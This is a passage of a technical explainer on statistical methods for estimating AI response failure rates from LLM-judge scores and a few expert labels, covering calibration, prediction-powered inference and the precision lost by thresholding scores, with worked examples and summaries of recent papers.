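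Bottomley and colleagues tested their model on three artificial datasets where they knew the answer:

| Dataset | True rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real samples from confirmed cases and from before the pandemic | 14% | 15% |
| Two groups of infected people with different averages | 20% | 19% |
| Two groups of uninfected people with different averages | 20% | 36% |

Getting the shape of the infected curve wrong did little harm, but getting the uninfected curve wrong nearly doubled the estimate. The model set the spread of the uninfected curve too small, so it counted uninfected people with higher antibody levels as infected.

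The same thing seems to have happened with real data from Kenya, where uninfected people's antibody levels varied between regions. Analysing blood donors region by region gave a weighted average infection rate of 18.9%, but fitting one mixture to the pooled donors gave 44.3%, higher than in any single region. The spread of the uninfected curve came from the coastal region alone, so some of the excess in the other surveys may have the same cause.

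This error could easily arise if a judge gives acceptable answers about medicine higher scores than acceptable answers about programming, and the labelled acceptable responses are all about programming. A mixture that uses the narrow curve fitted to those responses would count many of the acceptable medical answers as failures. Bottomley and colleagues' regional analysis suggests fitting each topic separately and averaging the failure rates, weighted by the number of responses in each topic. Each topic then needs its own labelled acceptable responses, and the highest-scoring ones matter most because they are the easiest to mistake for failures.

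## Turning scores into failure probabilities and averaging them

A mixture fit starts from the scores that failures and acceptable responses tend to get. An evaluator can instead start from a score and estimate the probability that a response with that score is a failure. If the labelled responses are a random sample of the target population, the evaluator can estimate this probability directly from them. The evaluator then assigns each target response the probability for its score, averages these probabilities, and uses the errors on the labelled responses to correct the average.

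For the invented judge, failures that score 4 make up 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 of the target sample, and all responses that score 4 make up 0.102. The probability of failure at a score of 4 is therefore 0.030 / 0.102, or 0.294.

| Score | Share of the target sample | Probability of failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.235 | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.015 |
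| 4 | 0.102 | 0.294 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.690 | 0.040 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.100 |

The average is 10%, which equals the true failure rate. A response that scores 4 counts as 0.294 of a failure and one that scores 3 counts as 0.1, so the evaluator never has to decide which responses to flag.

Expectation–maximization reaches the same probabilities by repeatedly refining an initial guess. Estimating them directly from the labels is simpler, but it requires stable calibration, meaning a given score implies the same probability of failure in both samples.

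### Why raw scores give the wrong average

Averaging uncalibrated scores can give a very inaccurate failure rate. If we rescale the invented judge's ratings to run from 0 to 1, their average is (2.073 − 1) / 4, or 27%, but the true failure rate is 10%.

Real judges can be just as far off. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge set-ups with workers who rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupation on a nine-point scale. In 25 set-ups, the judge agreed with the workers at least 60% of the time about which of two responses was better, counting ties as half. But the average score was wrong for all 33, and the median set-up scored 1.18 points too low. The workers rated 61.1% of responses acceptable (7 or higher), while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

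Shifting the scores to correct their average doesn't solve this. One set-up of GPT-OSS-120B gave scores averaging only 0.12 points above the workers', but the share of responses it rated acceptable was 17 percentage points too high because its scores were bunched near the cut-off. To estimate a failure rate, the evaluator should calibrate the scores against the failure labels.

### Four calibrators

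A calibrator is a function that turns a score into a probability of failure. Suppose experts label 200 random responses and find 22 failures, or 11%. By chance, this sample has a slightly larger share of high scores than the target sample. For example, 7% of its responses score 5, compared with 5.8% in the target sample. The table shows the results of using four common calibrators with this sample.

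| Score | Labelled responses | Failures | Bins | Isotonic | Platt | Linear | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.009 | −0.032 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 45 | 3 | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.033 | 0.092 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 31 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.114 | 0.216 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 22 | 7 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.340 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 14 | 10 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.642 | 0.464 | 0.690 |
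| Average over the target sample | | | 10.0% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

**Bins.** The evaluator groups the scores and uses the share of failures in each group. In the table, each score is its own bin.

**Isotonic regression** finds the curve that fits the labels with the least squared error among all curves that never fall as the score rises. In the table, the failure share falls from 0.067 at a score of 2 to 0.032 at a score of 3, so the method merges the two groups and gives both scores the combined share of 4 failures in 76 responses, or 0.053.

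The usual procedure is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. Take six labelled responses in order of score, with 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable response: 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The algorithm works through them from left to right:

1. The second label is higher than the first, so both stay as they are.
2. The third label, 0, is lower than the 1 before it. The algorithm merges the two into a block with an average of 0.5.
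3. The fourth label, 0, is lower than 0.5. It joins the block, whose average falls to 0.33.
4. The last two labels are higher than 0.33, so they stay as they are.

The fitted probabilities are 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 1 and 1. The algorithm has in effect grouped the scores into three bins without preset boundaries. It assigned a probability of exactly 0 from one label and exactly 1 from two, which shows how easily it can overfit when there is little data.

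**Platt scaling.** This fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × score)))

For the sample above, a is −5.99 and b is 1.32. If the score is a probability, the evaluator first converts it to log odds. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) tested Platt scaling on scores that the evaluator model ArmoRM gave to answers to maths problems. With 100 labels, Platt scaling reduced the mean squared error on the other answers from 0.468 to 0.202. Always guessing 50% would give an error of 0.25, so the raw scores were less accurate as probabilities than a constant guess, even though the share of correct answers rose from 8% in the lowest of twelve score bins to 92% in the highest.

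**Linear calibration** fits a straight line by least squares. It assigns a failure probability of −0.032 to a score of 1, which is impossible for a single response but harmless in an average.

All four averages are within 0.1 percentage points of the true rate, while the labelled sample alone gives 11%. The calibrators remove most of the sampling error because they account for the link between high scores and failures, and for the target sample having fewer high scores. The choice of calibrator hardly affects the average here. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, found something similar with a synthetic judge whose ratings from 1 to 5 were off by 0.71 points on average. Both a straight line and a flexible neural network brought the average to within 0.08 points of GPT-4's reference ratings, with either 100 or 1,500 labels. The network predicted individual ratings better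 than the line once it had 1,500 labels, with an average error of 0.32 points compared with 0.36.

### Correcting with the labelled residuals

A calibrator can still be wrong. The straight line gives a score of 3 a probability of 0.216, about twice the true one. The evaluator can correct for such errors with the residuals, which are the labels (1 or 0) minus the predicted probabilities. Write Y for the label and f for the prediction. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses

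estimate = average of f over the target sample + average of (Y − f) over the labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) works even with uncalibrated scores. The invented judge's rescaled ratings average 26.8% in the target sample and 28.6in the labelled sample, where 11% of responses are failures. The average residual is therefore 11% − 28.6% = −17.6 percentage points. Adding it to the target sample's average gives a PPI estimate of 26.8% − 17.6% = 9.2%.

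PPI is unbiased because the expected values of its two averages add up to the failure rate, π. The first average has an expected value of E[f], and the second has an expected value of π − E[f]. This holds for any f that the evaluator fixes in advance, even random numbers. A poor f only makes the estimate noisier.

The augmented estimator is older and differs in one detail:

estimate = average of f over both samples together + average of (Y − f) over the labelled sample

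Its full name is augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), and statisticians developed it in the 1990s for studies with missing outcomes. Here the missing outcomes are the expert labels of the target responses.

For all four calibrators in the table, the residuals on the labels used to fit them average exactly zero, so averaging the calibrated probabilities over both samples already gives the augmented estimate. But using the same labels to fit and to correct brings back a small bias, because f is no longer fixed in advance. Cross-fitting removes this bias, as it does when labels are used to choose a threshold, but the residual term is then no longer zero, so the evaluator has to keep it.

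The cancellation requires E[f] to be the same in both samples, so the labeled responses must be a random sample of the target population. If the evaluator instead labeled 100 failures and 100 acceptable responses, calibrating on them would give roughly the same probabilities as the 50% starting guess in the expectation–maximization example, and so the same estimate of 32%. The residuals would still average zero, so checking their average would not reveal the error.

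Labelling more of the high-scoring responses doesn't bias the estimate if the evaluator knows the sampling probabilities and weights the residuals accordingly. With a five-point rating and one bin per score, the weights are unnecessary, because the share of failures at a score doesn't depend on how many of its responses are labelled. Choosing how many responses to label at each score can also reduce the number of labels needed. For the invented judge, the best way to divide 200 labels is about 44 for each score from 1 to 4 and 25 for a score of 5. With 2,000 target responses, this lowers the standard error to 1.6 percentage points, from 1.8 when the responses to label are chosen at random.

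### How calibration affects precision

Let m be the number of labelled responses and w their share of all responses, labelled and unlabelled. For a fixed f, the augmented estimate has

variance = [w Var(Y) + (1 − w) Var(Y − f)] / m

The variance of the estimate from labels alone is Var(Y)/m, so the judge helps only if the residuals vary less than the labels do. The table applies this to the invented judge with 200 random labels and 2,000 target responses. Its last two rows use the best possible line and the true probabilities.

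| Estimate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Share of failures among the labels | 2.12 |
| PPI with rescaled ratings | 2.28 |
| Augmented, with rescaled ratings | 2.17 |
| Augmented, with linear calibration | 1.87 |
| Augmented, with the true failure probabilities | 1.79 |

With the rescaled ratings, both estimates are worse than one based on the labels alone. The ratings put responses in a sensible order, but they are too spread out, so the residuals vary more than the labels. With the true probabilities, the 200 labels give an estimate about as precise as 280 labels would without the judge.

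PPI does slightly worse than the augmented estimator because it leaves the labelled responses out of the first average. The difference is small when the target sample is ten times as large as the labelled one. But if the two samples are the same size, PPI with the true probabilities has exactly the same variance as the labels alone, while the augmented estimator's variance is 16% lower.

PPI++, the tuned version of PPI, adds a multiplier λ:

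estimate = share of failures among the labels + λ × (average of f over the target sample − average of f over the labelled sample)

With λ = 0, the evaluator ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. PPI++ chooses the λ with the lowest estimated variance. Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that linear calibration matches PPI++ to first order, meaning that the difference between the two estimates shrinks faster than their standard errors as the labelled sample grows. They match because the calibration line's intercept appears in both averages and cancels, leaving only the slope, which scales the judge's scores as λ does.

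The equivalence holds only if λ can take any value. The official PPI++ software limits λ to between 0 and 1, which makes the estimate less accurate if a judge's scores are too bunched together and need stretching. In a simulation with 16 unlabelled items for every labelled one, the restricted version had a typical error of 2.08 percentage points, compared with 1.96 for linear calibration.

A straight line is enough for a yes-or-no verdict, because a line can pass through any two probabilities. Chen and colleagues show that PPI++ is therefore already the most efficient estimator for verdicts. With three or more possible scores, a curve can do better. Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that in large samples, isotonic calibration has the lowest variance of all methods that transform the score without reversing its order. If the true probability of failure never falls as the score rises, no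 transformation does better. For the invented judge, the gain over a straight line is at most the difference between 1.87 and 1.79. The theorem also doesn't cover the error from estimating the curve from a small sample, which is greater for isotonic regression than for a line.

### Small gains with real judges

The same paper tested these methods on two public sets of AI responses that already had scores from several evaluator models. In the first, the goal was to estimate how often people preferred a given model's responses. In the second, each item was a pair of responses, one correct and one incorrect, and the goal was to estimate how often the correct one came first. The table shows how much each method reduced the variance compared with using labels alone, averaged over evaluators and 200 random splits.

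| Method | Preferences, 100 labels | Preferences, 400 labels | Correctness, 100 labels | Correctness, 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPI++, restricted | 2.7% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Linear | 3.1% | 2.8% | 10.1% | 10.5% |
| Isotonic | 2.4% | 2.6% | 8.9% | 8.9% |

With uncalibrated scores and 100 labels, PPI had a typical error of about 70 percentage points on both tasks, compared with about 4 points for the labels alone. Scores between 0 and 1 couldn't produce a typical error much above 10 points, so some evaluators' scores must have been on a much wider scale. Calibration is essential with such scores, but here it mostly removed the error that the raw scores had added. Someone with 100 preference labels would gain about as much from labelling three more responses as from adding the calibrated scores.

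The gains are small because these scores predict the labels poorly. With a large target sample, the estimate's variance falls by roughly the share of label variation that the calibrated score explains. This share is 32% for the invented judge, far higher than in either test. Lyu and Thompson found that calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings, and their precision gains were also small at best. Gains could be larger for clearly defined failures.

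With very few labels, the gains can disappear. Van der Laan and van der Laan also ranked eight models by how often people preferred them. With 25 labels per model, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.606 for labels alone and 0.599 with linear calibration. With 100 labels, both methods gave 0.846, and with 400 they gave 0.940 and 0.941, respectively.

Intervals can also be too narrow. In simulations with 20 labels, the 95% intervals from isotonic calibration contained the true value only 81% to 87% of the time. Leaving each labelled item out of its own calibration raised this to 91% to 93%, but made the estimates less accurate. More complex calibrators can fail badly. With 20 labels and strongly miscalibrated scores, the typical error with a neural network was almost ten times that from using the labels alone. In its worst run, the network gave nearly the same prediction for every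 item, and the tuning step multiplied the tiny differences between predictions by 1,238.

### Intervals that include the calibrator's error

An interval that treats the calibrator as exact leaves out most of the uncertainty when labels are scarce. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) measured this effect using five AI systems' answers to each of 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and the "expert" labels were quality scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much. The target was each system's average quality on a scale from 0 to 1, but the method works the same way for a failure rate.

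The recommended calibrator has two stages. The first fits a smooth function of the judge score and the response length, because judges often favour long answers regardless of quality. The second applies isotonic regression to the first stage's output. The final estimate is the average calibrated score over all responses plus the average residual, where each residual comes from a calibrator fitted without that response.

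The interval comes from resampling the prompts 2,000 times, refitting the calibrator each time and taking the spread of the estimates. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true average, for samples of 250 to 2,500 prompts with 5% or 25% of them labelled.

| Interval | Share containing the true value |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0% |
| Calibrated, with the calibrator treated as exact | 15–52% |
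| Calibrated, refitted with one group of labels left out at a time | 70–89% |
| Calibrated, with residual correction and 2,000 resamples | 93–99% |

The raw scores' intervals failed every time because they were narrow and centred on the wrong value. With 5% of 1,000 prompts labelled, uncertainty about the calibrator made up about 90% of the variance, which explains the second row. The last method reached 93% even with 250 prompts and about a dozen labels. But these labels were detailed scores, and a dozen yes-or-no labels would give the evaluator much less information, particularly if failures are rare.

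Calibration reduced the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023 but improved comparisons between systems much less. The raw scores ordered 90.9% of pairs correctly, calibration on the judge score alone raised this to 91.8%, and adding response length raised it to 94.4%. The accuracy and coverage figures exclude one of the five systems, which gave deliberately unhelpful answers and for which the calibration did not hold.

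These results use GPT-5 as the expert, so they measure agreement with a stronger model, not with people. The coverage should also hold for human labels, because the method doesn't depend on where the labels come from. The gain in accuracy may not hold, because two models from the same company could agree with each other more than either agrees with human experts.

### Score buckets at Pinterest

Pinterest uses calibrated bins to track how often users see certain kinds of content, such as AI-generated images. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, describe the system, which covers about 100 experiments a day. An ordinary classifier gives every item a score from 0 to 1, and a language model provides the labels. Labelling every experimental group every day would take about a billion labels a year for each type of content, so the company calibrates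 the classifier once on its overall traffic and reuses the result for each group:

estimate = Σ c(b) × p(b)

Here c(b) is the share of the group's views that fall in score bucket b, and p(b) is the share of views in that bucket that show the content in question. The company knows c(b) from its logs, so the variance comes from the calibration:

variance = Σ c(b)² × Var(p(b))

The estimate has no residual term for the individual group, so it is correct only if p(b) is the same for that group as for the overall traffic.

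The simplest version uses ten buckets of equal width. About 80% of views fall in the lowest one, so a sample drawn in proportion to views would leave few labels for the others. Pinterest samples in proportion to views multiplied by score, which gives every bucket at least 7% of the labels, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. For rare content, it starts with many narrow buckets and merges adjacent ones until each has enough labels and positive cases.

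The company has checked the estimates about 300 times against fresh language-model labels. The estimates' 95% intervals contained the labelled estimate in 92% of checks, which is reasonable because the labelled estimate has its own random error. But no people were involved in these checks, and the checks can't detect the language model's mistakes because those mistakes affect both estimates equally.

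The three experiments that Xu and colleagues report in detail are less reassuring about differences between groups. In one, Pinterest filtered out items that had high scores for either of two types of content.

| | Language-model labels | Score buckets |
|---|---|---|
| First type, without filter | 3.61% | 3.81% |
| First type, with filter | 2.91% | 2.78% |
| Second type, without filter | 1.32% | 1.36% |
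| Second type, with filter | 1.01% | 0.87% |

The reductions estimated from the buckets are 1.03 and 0.49 percentage points, about one and a half times the 0.70 and 0.31 points estimated from the labels. The last of the four bucket estimates, 0.87%, is just below the labels' 95% interval of 0.91% to 1.11%, although the paper states that all four lie within their intervals. Random error could account for much of the difference between the two sets of reductions, since those estimated from the labels are imprecise.

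In a second experiment, a redesigned menu icon changed neither estimate significantly, as expected. The third involved a small change that the labels couldn't confirm, with 3.83% in one group and 3.67% in the other. The daily difference estimated from the buckets was almost always in the same direction and averaged 0.16 points. Xu and colleagues count the days on which the difference was positive or negative and report a p-value below 0.001. That test assumes the days are independent. If the same users stay in each group throughout, a chance difference between the groups in what they like to look at could persist from day to day and produce the same pattern.

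## How much precision a threshold costs

A threshold discards the difference between a 4 and a 5, and the resulting loss of precision can be calculated. The loss is much smaller than the gap in precision between published methods, because those methods usually differ in their estimators as well as in whether they keep the score.

### The information in a score

Suppose first that the evaluator knows both class score distributions. A target response with score s adds log g(s) to the log-likelihood, where g(s) = π f₁(s) + (1 − π) f₀(s). The derivative of log g(s) with respect to the failure rate π is

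u(s) = [f₁(s) − f₀(s)] / g(s)

A positive u means that the response is evidence for a higher failure rate, and a negative u means the opposite. At the true failure rate, u averages zero over the target population. Its variance is the Fisher information that one response carries about π:

I = Σ g(s) u(s)² = Σ [f₁(s) − f₀(s)]² / g(s)

Under the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate from n responses can have a variance below 1/(nI). Maximum likelihood reaches this bound in large samples, so 1/I is the lowest possible variance constant. The sum below is for the invented judge at a failure rate of 10%.

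| Score | f₁ − f₀ | Share of the target sample, g | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.45 | 0.455 | 0.445 |
| 2 | −0.15 | 0.235 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.150 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.102 | 0.475 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.058 | 2.490 |
| Total | | 1.000 | 3.505 |

The variance constant for the full score is 1/3.505, or 0.285. Responses that score 5 supply 71% of the information, although they make up less than 6% of the sample. A score of 3 supplies none, because it is equally common in both classes.

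A verdict is a score with only two values. If Q is the flagged share and J is Youden's J, the sum has two terms:

J²/Q + J²/(1 − Q) = J² / [Q(1 − Q)]

The information in a thresholded verdict is one over the variance constant of the Rogan–Gladen correction with known error rates. At "4 or more", the best threshold, the information is 2.68 and the variance constant is 0.373. The verdict keeps 76% of the continuous score's information, so an evaluator who uses it needs 31% more target responses for the same precision.

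No threshold can raise the information. To see why, suppose the evaluator stops distinguishing between two scores, a and b. The information falls by

{g(a) g(b) / [g(a) + g(b)]} × [u(a) − u(b)]²

This loss is never negative, and it is zero only if u is the same for both scores, which means they have the same likelihood ratio. Applying any threshold amounts to a series of such mergers. Landesberg and Narayan prove a more general version, in which replacing a judge's score with a coarser one never lowers the bound on the variance.

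By the formula, a threshold of "4 or more" loses 0.71 units of information by merging 4 with 5, and only 0.11 by merging 1, 2 and 3. An evaluator who kept three grades (1 to 3, 4, and 5) would retain 97% of the information, with a variance constant of 0.295. Averaging the corrected rates at the two strictest thresholds gives the same constant, so adding a second threshold recovers most of the information lost by using one.

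### How the cost varies

The cost of a threshold depends on the failure rate, even when the evaluator always picks the best threshold for that rate.

| Failure rate | Variance constant, full score | Variance constant, best threshold | Extra target responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.159 | 0.186 ("5 only") | 17% |
| 10% | 0.285 | 0.373 ("4 or more") | 31% |
| 30% | 0.482 | 0.560 ("4 or more") | 16% |
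| 50% | 0.553 | 0.667 ("4 or more") | 20% |

The running example is therefore an unfavorable case for thresholds. At a failure rate near 10%, the cutoffs "4 or more" and "5 only" are almost equally good, and each discards information that the other keeps.

Thresholding a continuous score can lose more information. Suppose both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread and close averages, as with a weak judge. The best single threshold then keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the information, so the evaluator needs 57% more responses to reach the same precision. Two thresholds keep 81%.

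### A full score needs good weights

Keeping all the scores doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate. The average rating had a variance constant of 0.371, hardly better than the best threshold's. If an evaluator assigns a number to each score and corrects the average, the estimate uses a share of the information equal to the squared correlation between those numbers and u(s) in the target population. For the ratings 1 to 5, this share is 77%.

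When failures are rarer, averaging the ratings gives a less precise estimate than using a threshold. At a failure rate of 2%, the average rating's variance constant is 0.296, 59% higher than that of "5 only".

### Calibrated probabilities contain the same information

The mixture approach weights scores by u(s), and the calibration approach replaces them with probabilities of failure. These turn out to be the same numbers on different scales. The calibrated probability at score s is w(s) = π f₁(s) / g(s). Subtracting π gives

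w(s) − π = π [f₁(s) − g(s)] / g(s)

Since g is a mixture, f₁ − g equals (1 − π)(f₁ − f₀), so

w(s) = π + π(1 − π) u(s)

For a score of 5, u is 6.55, and the probability is 0.10 + 0.09 × 6.55 = 0.69, as in the calibration table. Taking the variance of both sides gives

Var(w) = π²(1 − π)² I

For the invented judge this is 0.0081 × 3.505, or 0.0284. The expert labels have a variance of 0.09, so the calibrated score explains 32% of it. Write R² for this share. Rearranging the formula gives a variance constant of

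1/I = π(1 − π) / R²

For a verdict, R² is the squared phi coefficient, so the formula gives the earlier rule that the best threshold is the one with the highest phi. The best verdict explains 24% of the label variance, compared with 32% for the full score. If the class distributions are known, 2,000 full scores therefore give about as much precision as 631 expert labels, and 2,000 verdicts give about as much as 482.

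Both approaches assign the same amount of information to a score. But calibration also uses the failure rate in the labelled sample, while the mixture and the Rogan–Gladen correction do not.

### When labels are scarce

Sampling error in the labelled set shrinks the advantage of using the full score. With 2,000 target responses and 100 labels per class, the Rogan–Gladen correction at "5 only" has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. Replacing each score with its likelihood weight u(s), and estimating the average weight in each class from the labels, reduces the standard error to 3.7 points. The full score reduces the target sample's contribution to the variance from 1.9 to 1.4 squared points, but the labelled acceptable responses contribute about 11 squared points with either method.

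A joint fit of the failure rate and both class distributions does better, with a standard error of 3.5 points in large-sample theory. It accounts for the label noise when it weights the scores. With a single threshold and separately sampled classes, a joint fit gives the ordinary Rogan–Gladen estimate, so that estimate's standard error of 3.8 points is a fair comparison. Using the threshold increases the variance by 18% here.

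If the 200 labels are instead a random sample from the target population, the evaluator can also use prediction-powered inference (PPI). The next table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for each combination of the two choices. "PPI" in the table means the tuned or augmented form with well-calibrated probabilities.

| Estimator | Best verdict | Full score |
|---|---|---|
| Correction using class score distributions only | 4.0 | 3.3 |
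| PPI | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The labels alone give 2.1. Thresholding the score raises the variance by 43% in the first row and by 9% in the second. Switching from the correction to PPI, with the same verdicts, cuts the variance by a factor of 4.6. For this judge, the choice of estimator matters far more than the threshold, and keeping the full score doesn't make up for using the correction. An evaluator limited to verdicts with PPI could recover the lost precision with about 20 more labels.

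Variance formulas from Chen and colleagues explain why the rows are so far apart. They derive the variance of a joint maximum-likelihood fit to verdicts and randomly chosen labels. Taking one over each variance as a measure of precision, some algebra on their formulas gives

precision of the joint fit = precision of the labels alone + precision of the Rogan–Gladen estimate

In large samples, PPI with verdicts is a weighted average of the share of failures among the labels and the Rogan–Gladen corrected rate, with weights proportional to the inverse of their variances. For the invented judge, those variances are 4.5 and 16.0 squared percentage points, so the weights are 78% and 22%. Since 1/4.5 + 1/16.0 is about 1/3.5, the average has a variance of 3.5, which matches the 1.9-point standard error of PPI. The Rogan–Gladen correction on its own leaves out the share of failures among the labels,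 which is the more precise of the two estimates.

This also limits how much precision a threshold can lose. With PPI and an unlimited target sample, the variance is π(1 − π)(1 − R²)/m for m labels. At worst, a threshold destroys all the information in the score, which raises the variance to π(1 − π)/m. If the full score explains 10% of the label variance, no threshold can raise the variance by more than 11%. The variance of the correction, by contrast, grows without bound as J approaches zero.

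### Weak judges and verdicts

Fiedler makes a similar point about verdicts. The instability at low J comes from the Rogan–Gladen formula, not the estimation problem, since PPI++ "degrades more gracefully as judge quality falls". The standard errors below, in percentage points, assume a judge that is equally accurate on both classes, 200 random labels, 2,000 target responses and a failure rate of 50%. Using the labels alone gives a standard error of 3.5 points.

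| Youden's J | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

When the judge is useless, PPI++ can still estimate the failure rate from the labels alone, but the correction cannot. Fiedler's simulations compared two models whose accuracy differed by five percentage points. Measuring the judge separately on each model removed much of the correction's bias, but PPI++ still performed better.

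Fiedler's simulations and Chen and colleagues' formulas for these estimators show how much precision an evaluator can gain by changing the estimator while keeping the threshold. On Chatbot Arena, that change made Chen and colleagues' intervals about a third as long. Neither the simulations nor the formulas measure how much precision thresholding loses, because both start with a yes-or-no verdict.

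### What the cost means for a budget

Precision can also be bought, and Landesberg and Narayan derive how to divide a budget between judge scores and expert labels. Let n be the number of scored responses, including the labelled ones, and m the number of labels. If the variance is A/n + B/m, the best split is

m/n = √(cost of a score / cost of a label) × √(B/A)

For the augmented estimator, A is the variance that the calibrated score explains and B is the remaining variance. With the invented judge's full score, A is 0.028 and B is 0.062. If a label costs 100 times as much as a score, the evaluator should label about 15 of every 100 scored responses.

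With the best split for each signal, verdicts require a budget about 8% larger than full scores for the same variance. Using labels alone requires 28% more. These figures assume an accurate calibrator, and estimating one from few labels would reduce the 8% difference.

In Landesberg and Narayan's example, 50 of 1,000 responses (5%) were labelled, and most of the variance came from the calibrator. The formula put the best share to label at about 17%, so more labels would have helped much more than a finer score.

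### A direct contest

Landesberg and Narayan also compared calibrated scores directly with thresholded ones. They used 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and three target policies called verbose, terse and contrarian. People preferred the first answer in 50.5% of pairs. They applied the Rogan–Gladen correction at thresholds of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and used Lee and colleagues' confidence intervals. The table gives typical errors and interval half-widths as proportions.

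| Method | Typical error | Half-width of the 95% interval | Share of intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score | 0.004 | 0.015 | 96.4% |
| Correction, threshold 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.135 | 95.6% |
| Correction, threshold 0.6 (best) | 0.061 | 0.136 | 98.9% |

By these figures, the calibrated score had about one fifteenth of the error. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the gap both to the correction dividing by J, which averaged only 0.41, and to the threshold discarding the continuous signal. They did not test these causes separately. They gave both methods the same number of labels but don't report that number, which makes the table hard to interpret.

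An error of 0.004 is surprisingly small, because even if people had labelled all 9,999 pairs, the share preferring the first answer would estimate the general preference rate with a standard error of 0.005. The error can be smaller only if the target is the share in this particular set of pairs, or if the error measure leaves out the sampling noise in the labels, as it does in the paper's main benchmark. Even for this set, reaching 0.004 would take labels for more than half of the pairs, assuming the score explains about 23% of the variation in preferences. A judge with normally distributed scores and a J of 0.41 would explain roughly that much.

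The two half-widths don't imply the same number of labels either. Under the same assumption, a half-width of 0.015 requires about 3,600 labels, while the correction's half-width of 0.136 requires about 270. One possible explanation is that J was close to zero for one of the three policies. Because the correction divides by J, this would greatly widen its average interval, even with an average J of 0.41. In that case, the comparison mainly shows what happens to the correction when a judge fails on one policy.

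A second comparison in the same paper is easier to believe. Landesberg and Narayan varied the share of first-answer wins in the labelled sample. When that share matched the test data, the calibrated score had an error of 0.009 and the correction had an error of 0.032. Squaring the ratio of these errors gives a variance about 13 times as high for the correction, in line with the thirteenfold gain in sample efficiency that the paper cites elsewhere. The errors in the table would imply a variance ratio of around 230.

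Theory can roughly explain part of the factor of 13, and almost all of that part comes from the estimator. At a failure rate near 50% and a J of 0.41, the squared phi coefficient is about 0.17, so replacing the Rogan–Gladen correction with PPI on the same verdicts reduces the variance that comes from the labels by a factor of 1/0.17, or about 6. Keeping the full score raises the explained share from 17% to about 23%, which lowers the remaining variance by only another 8%. The rest of the factor could come from differences in J between policies. The contest is therefore strong evidence against using the Rogan–Gladen correction with fresh random labels, but weak evidence against using a threshold.

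### Tests where judges added little

Landesberg and Narayan also tested their method on short programming problems from the MBPP benchmark, where unit tests supplied the correct labels. The judge, again GPT-4o-mini, estimated the probability that a program would pass. They calibrated its scores on one GPT-4o set-up, then estimated the pass rates of two others with different prompts. The last column below is the standard error of the pass rate among the labelled programs alone, assuming a pass rate of 87% and independent programs.

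| Labels | Error, raw scores | Error, calibrated scores | Standard error, labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.048 |
| 97 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| 244 | 0.048 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 487 | 0.048 | 0.014 | 0.015 |

In these rows, the paper reports improvements of 18% to 70% over raw scores. Most of that improvement seems to come from the labels. All three set-ups passed about 87% of the tests, so the pass rate in the labelled sample would have been a good estimate for the other two. The labels-alone column probably understates the error, because the 974 programs came from only 257 problems. Even so, the judge appears to have added little when there were 97 or more labels.

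The workplace ratings that Lyu and Thompson studied support the same conclusion. A calibrated score that explains 8.5% of the variation in ratings, the most they found, could lower the standard error by only about 4%, even with an unlimited target sample. Collecting 9% more ratings would lower it by the same amount. Using a threshold instead of the score could not lose more precision than that. Only one worker rated each response, so disagreement between workers and the judges' mistakes both lower the 8.5% figure. Both limit the gain in the same way when estimating an average rating.

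Lyu and Thompson compare their result with a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. This limit may well apply when an evaluator tests a new frontier model with an older judge.

### Using confidence to split the verdicts

An evaluator can keep verdicts and still use part of the score. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) fits the failure rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate jointly to the labelled and unlabelled verdicts. It restricts sensitivity and the false-positive rate to 75% credible intervals calculated from the labelled counts. This keeps both rates plausible when labels are scarce, but introduces some bias if a true rate lies outside its interval.

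A second version sorts the responses into equally large groups by the judge's confidence, fits each group separately and averages the failure rates. Two responses with the same verdict can then count differently if the judge's confidence in them differs. The first version's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of methods that don't use groups. The grouped version's error was up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest competing method, with the largest gains when there were few labels.

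These are the best cases, and the two percentages have different baselines, so their difference doesn't show how much the score helps. The grouped version can also direct more labels to groups where the outcome is less certain, which itself improves precision. Still, the result suggests that an evaluator can recover useful information from a score without modelling its whole distribution.

### How to isolate the threshold's cost

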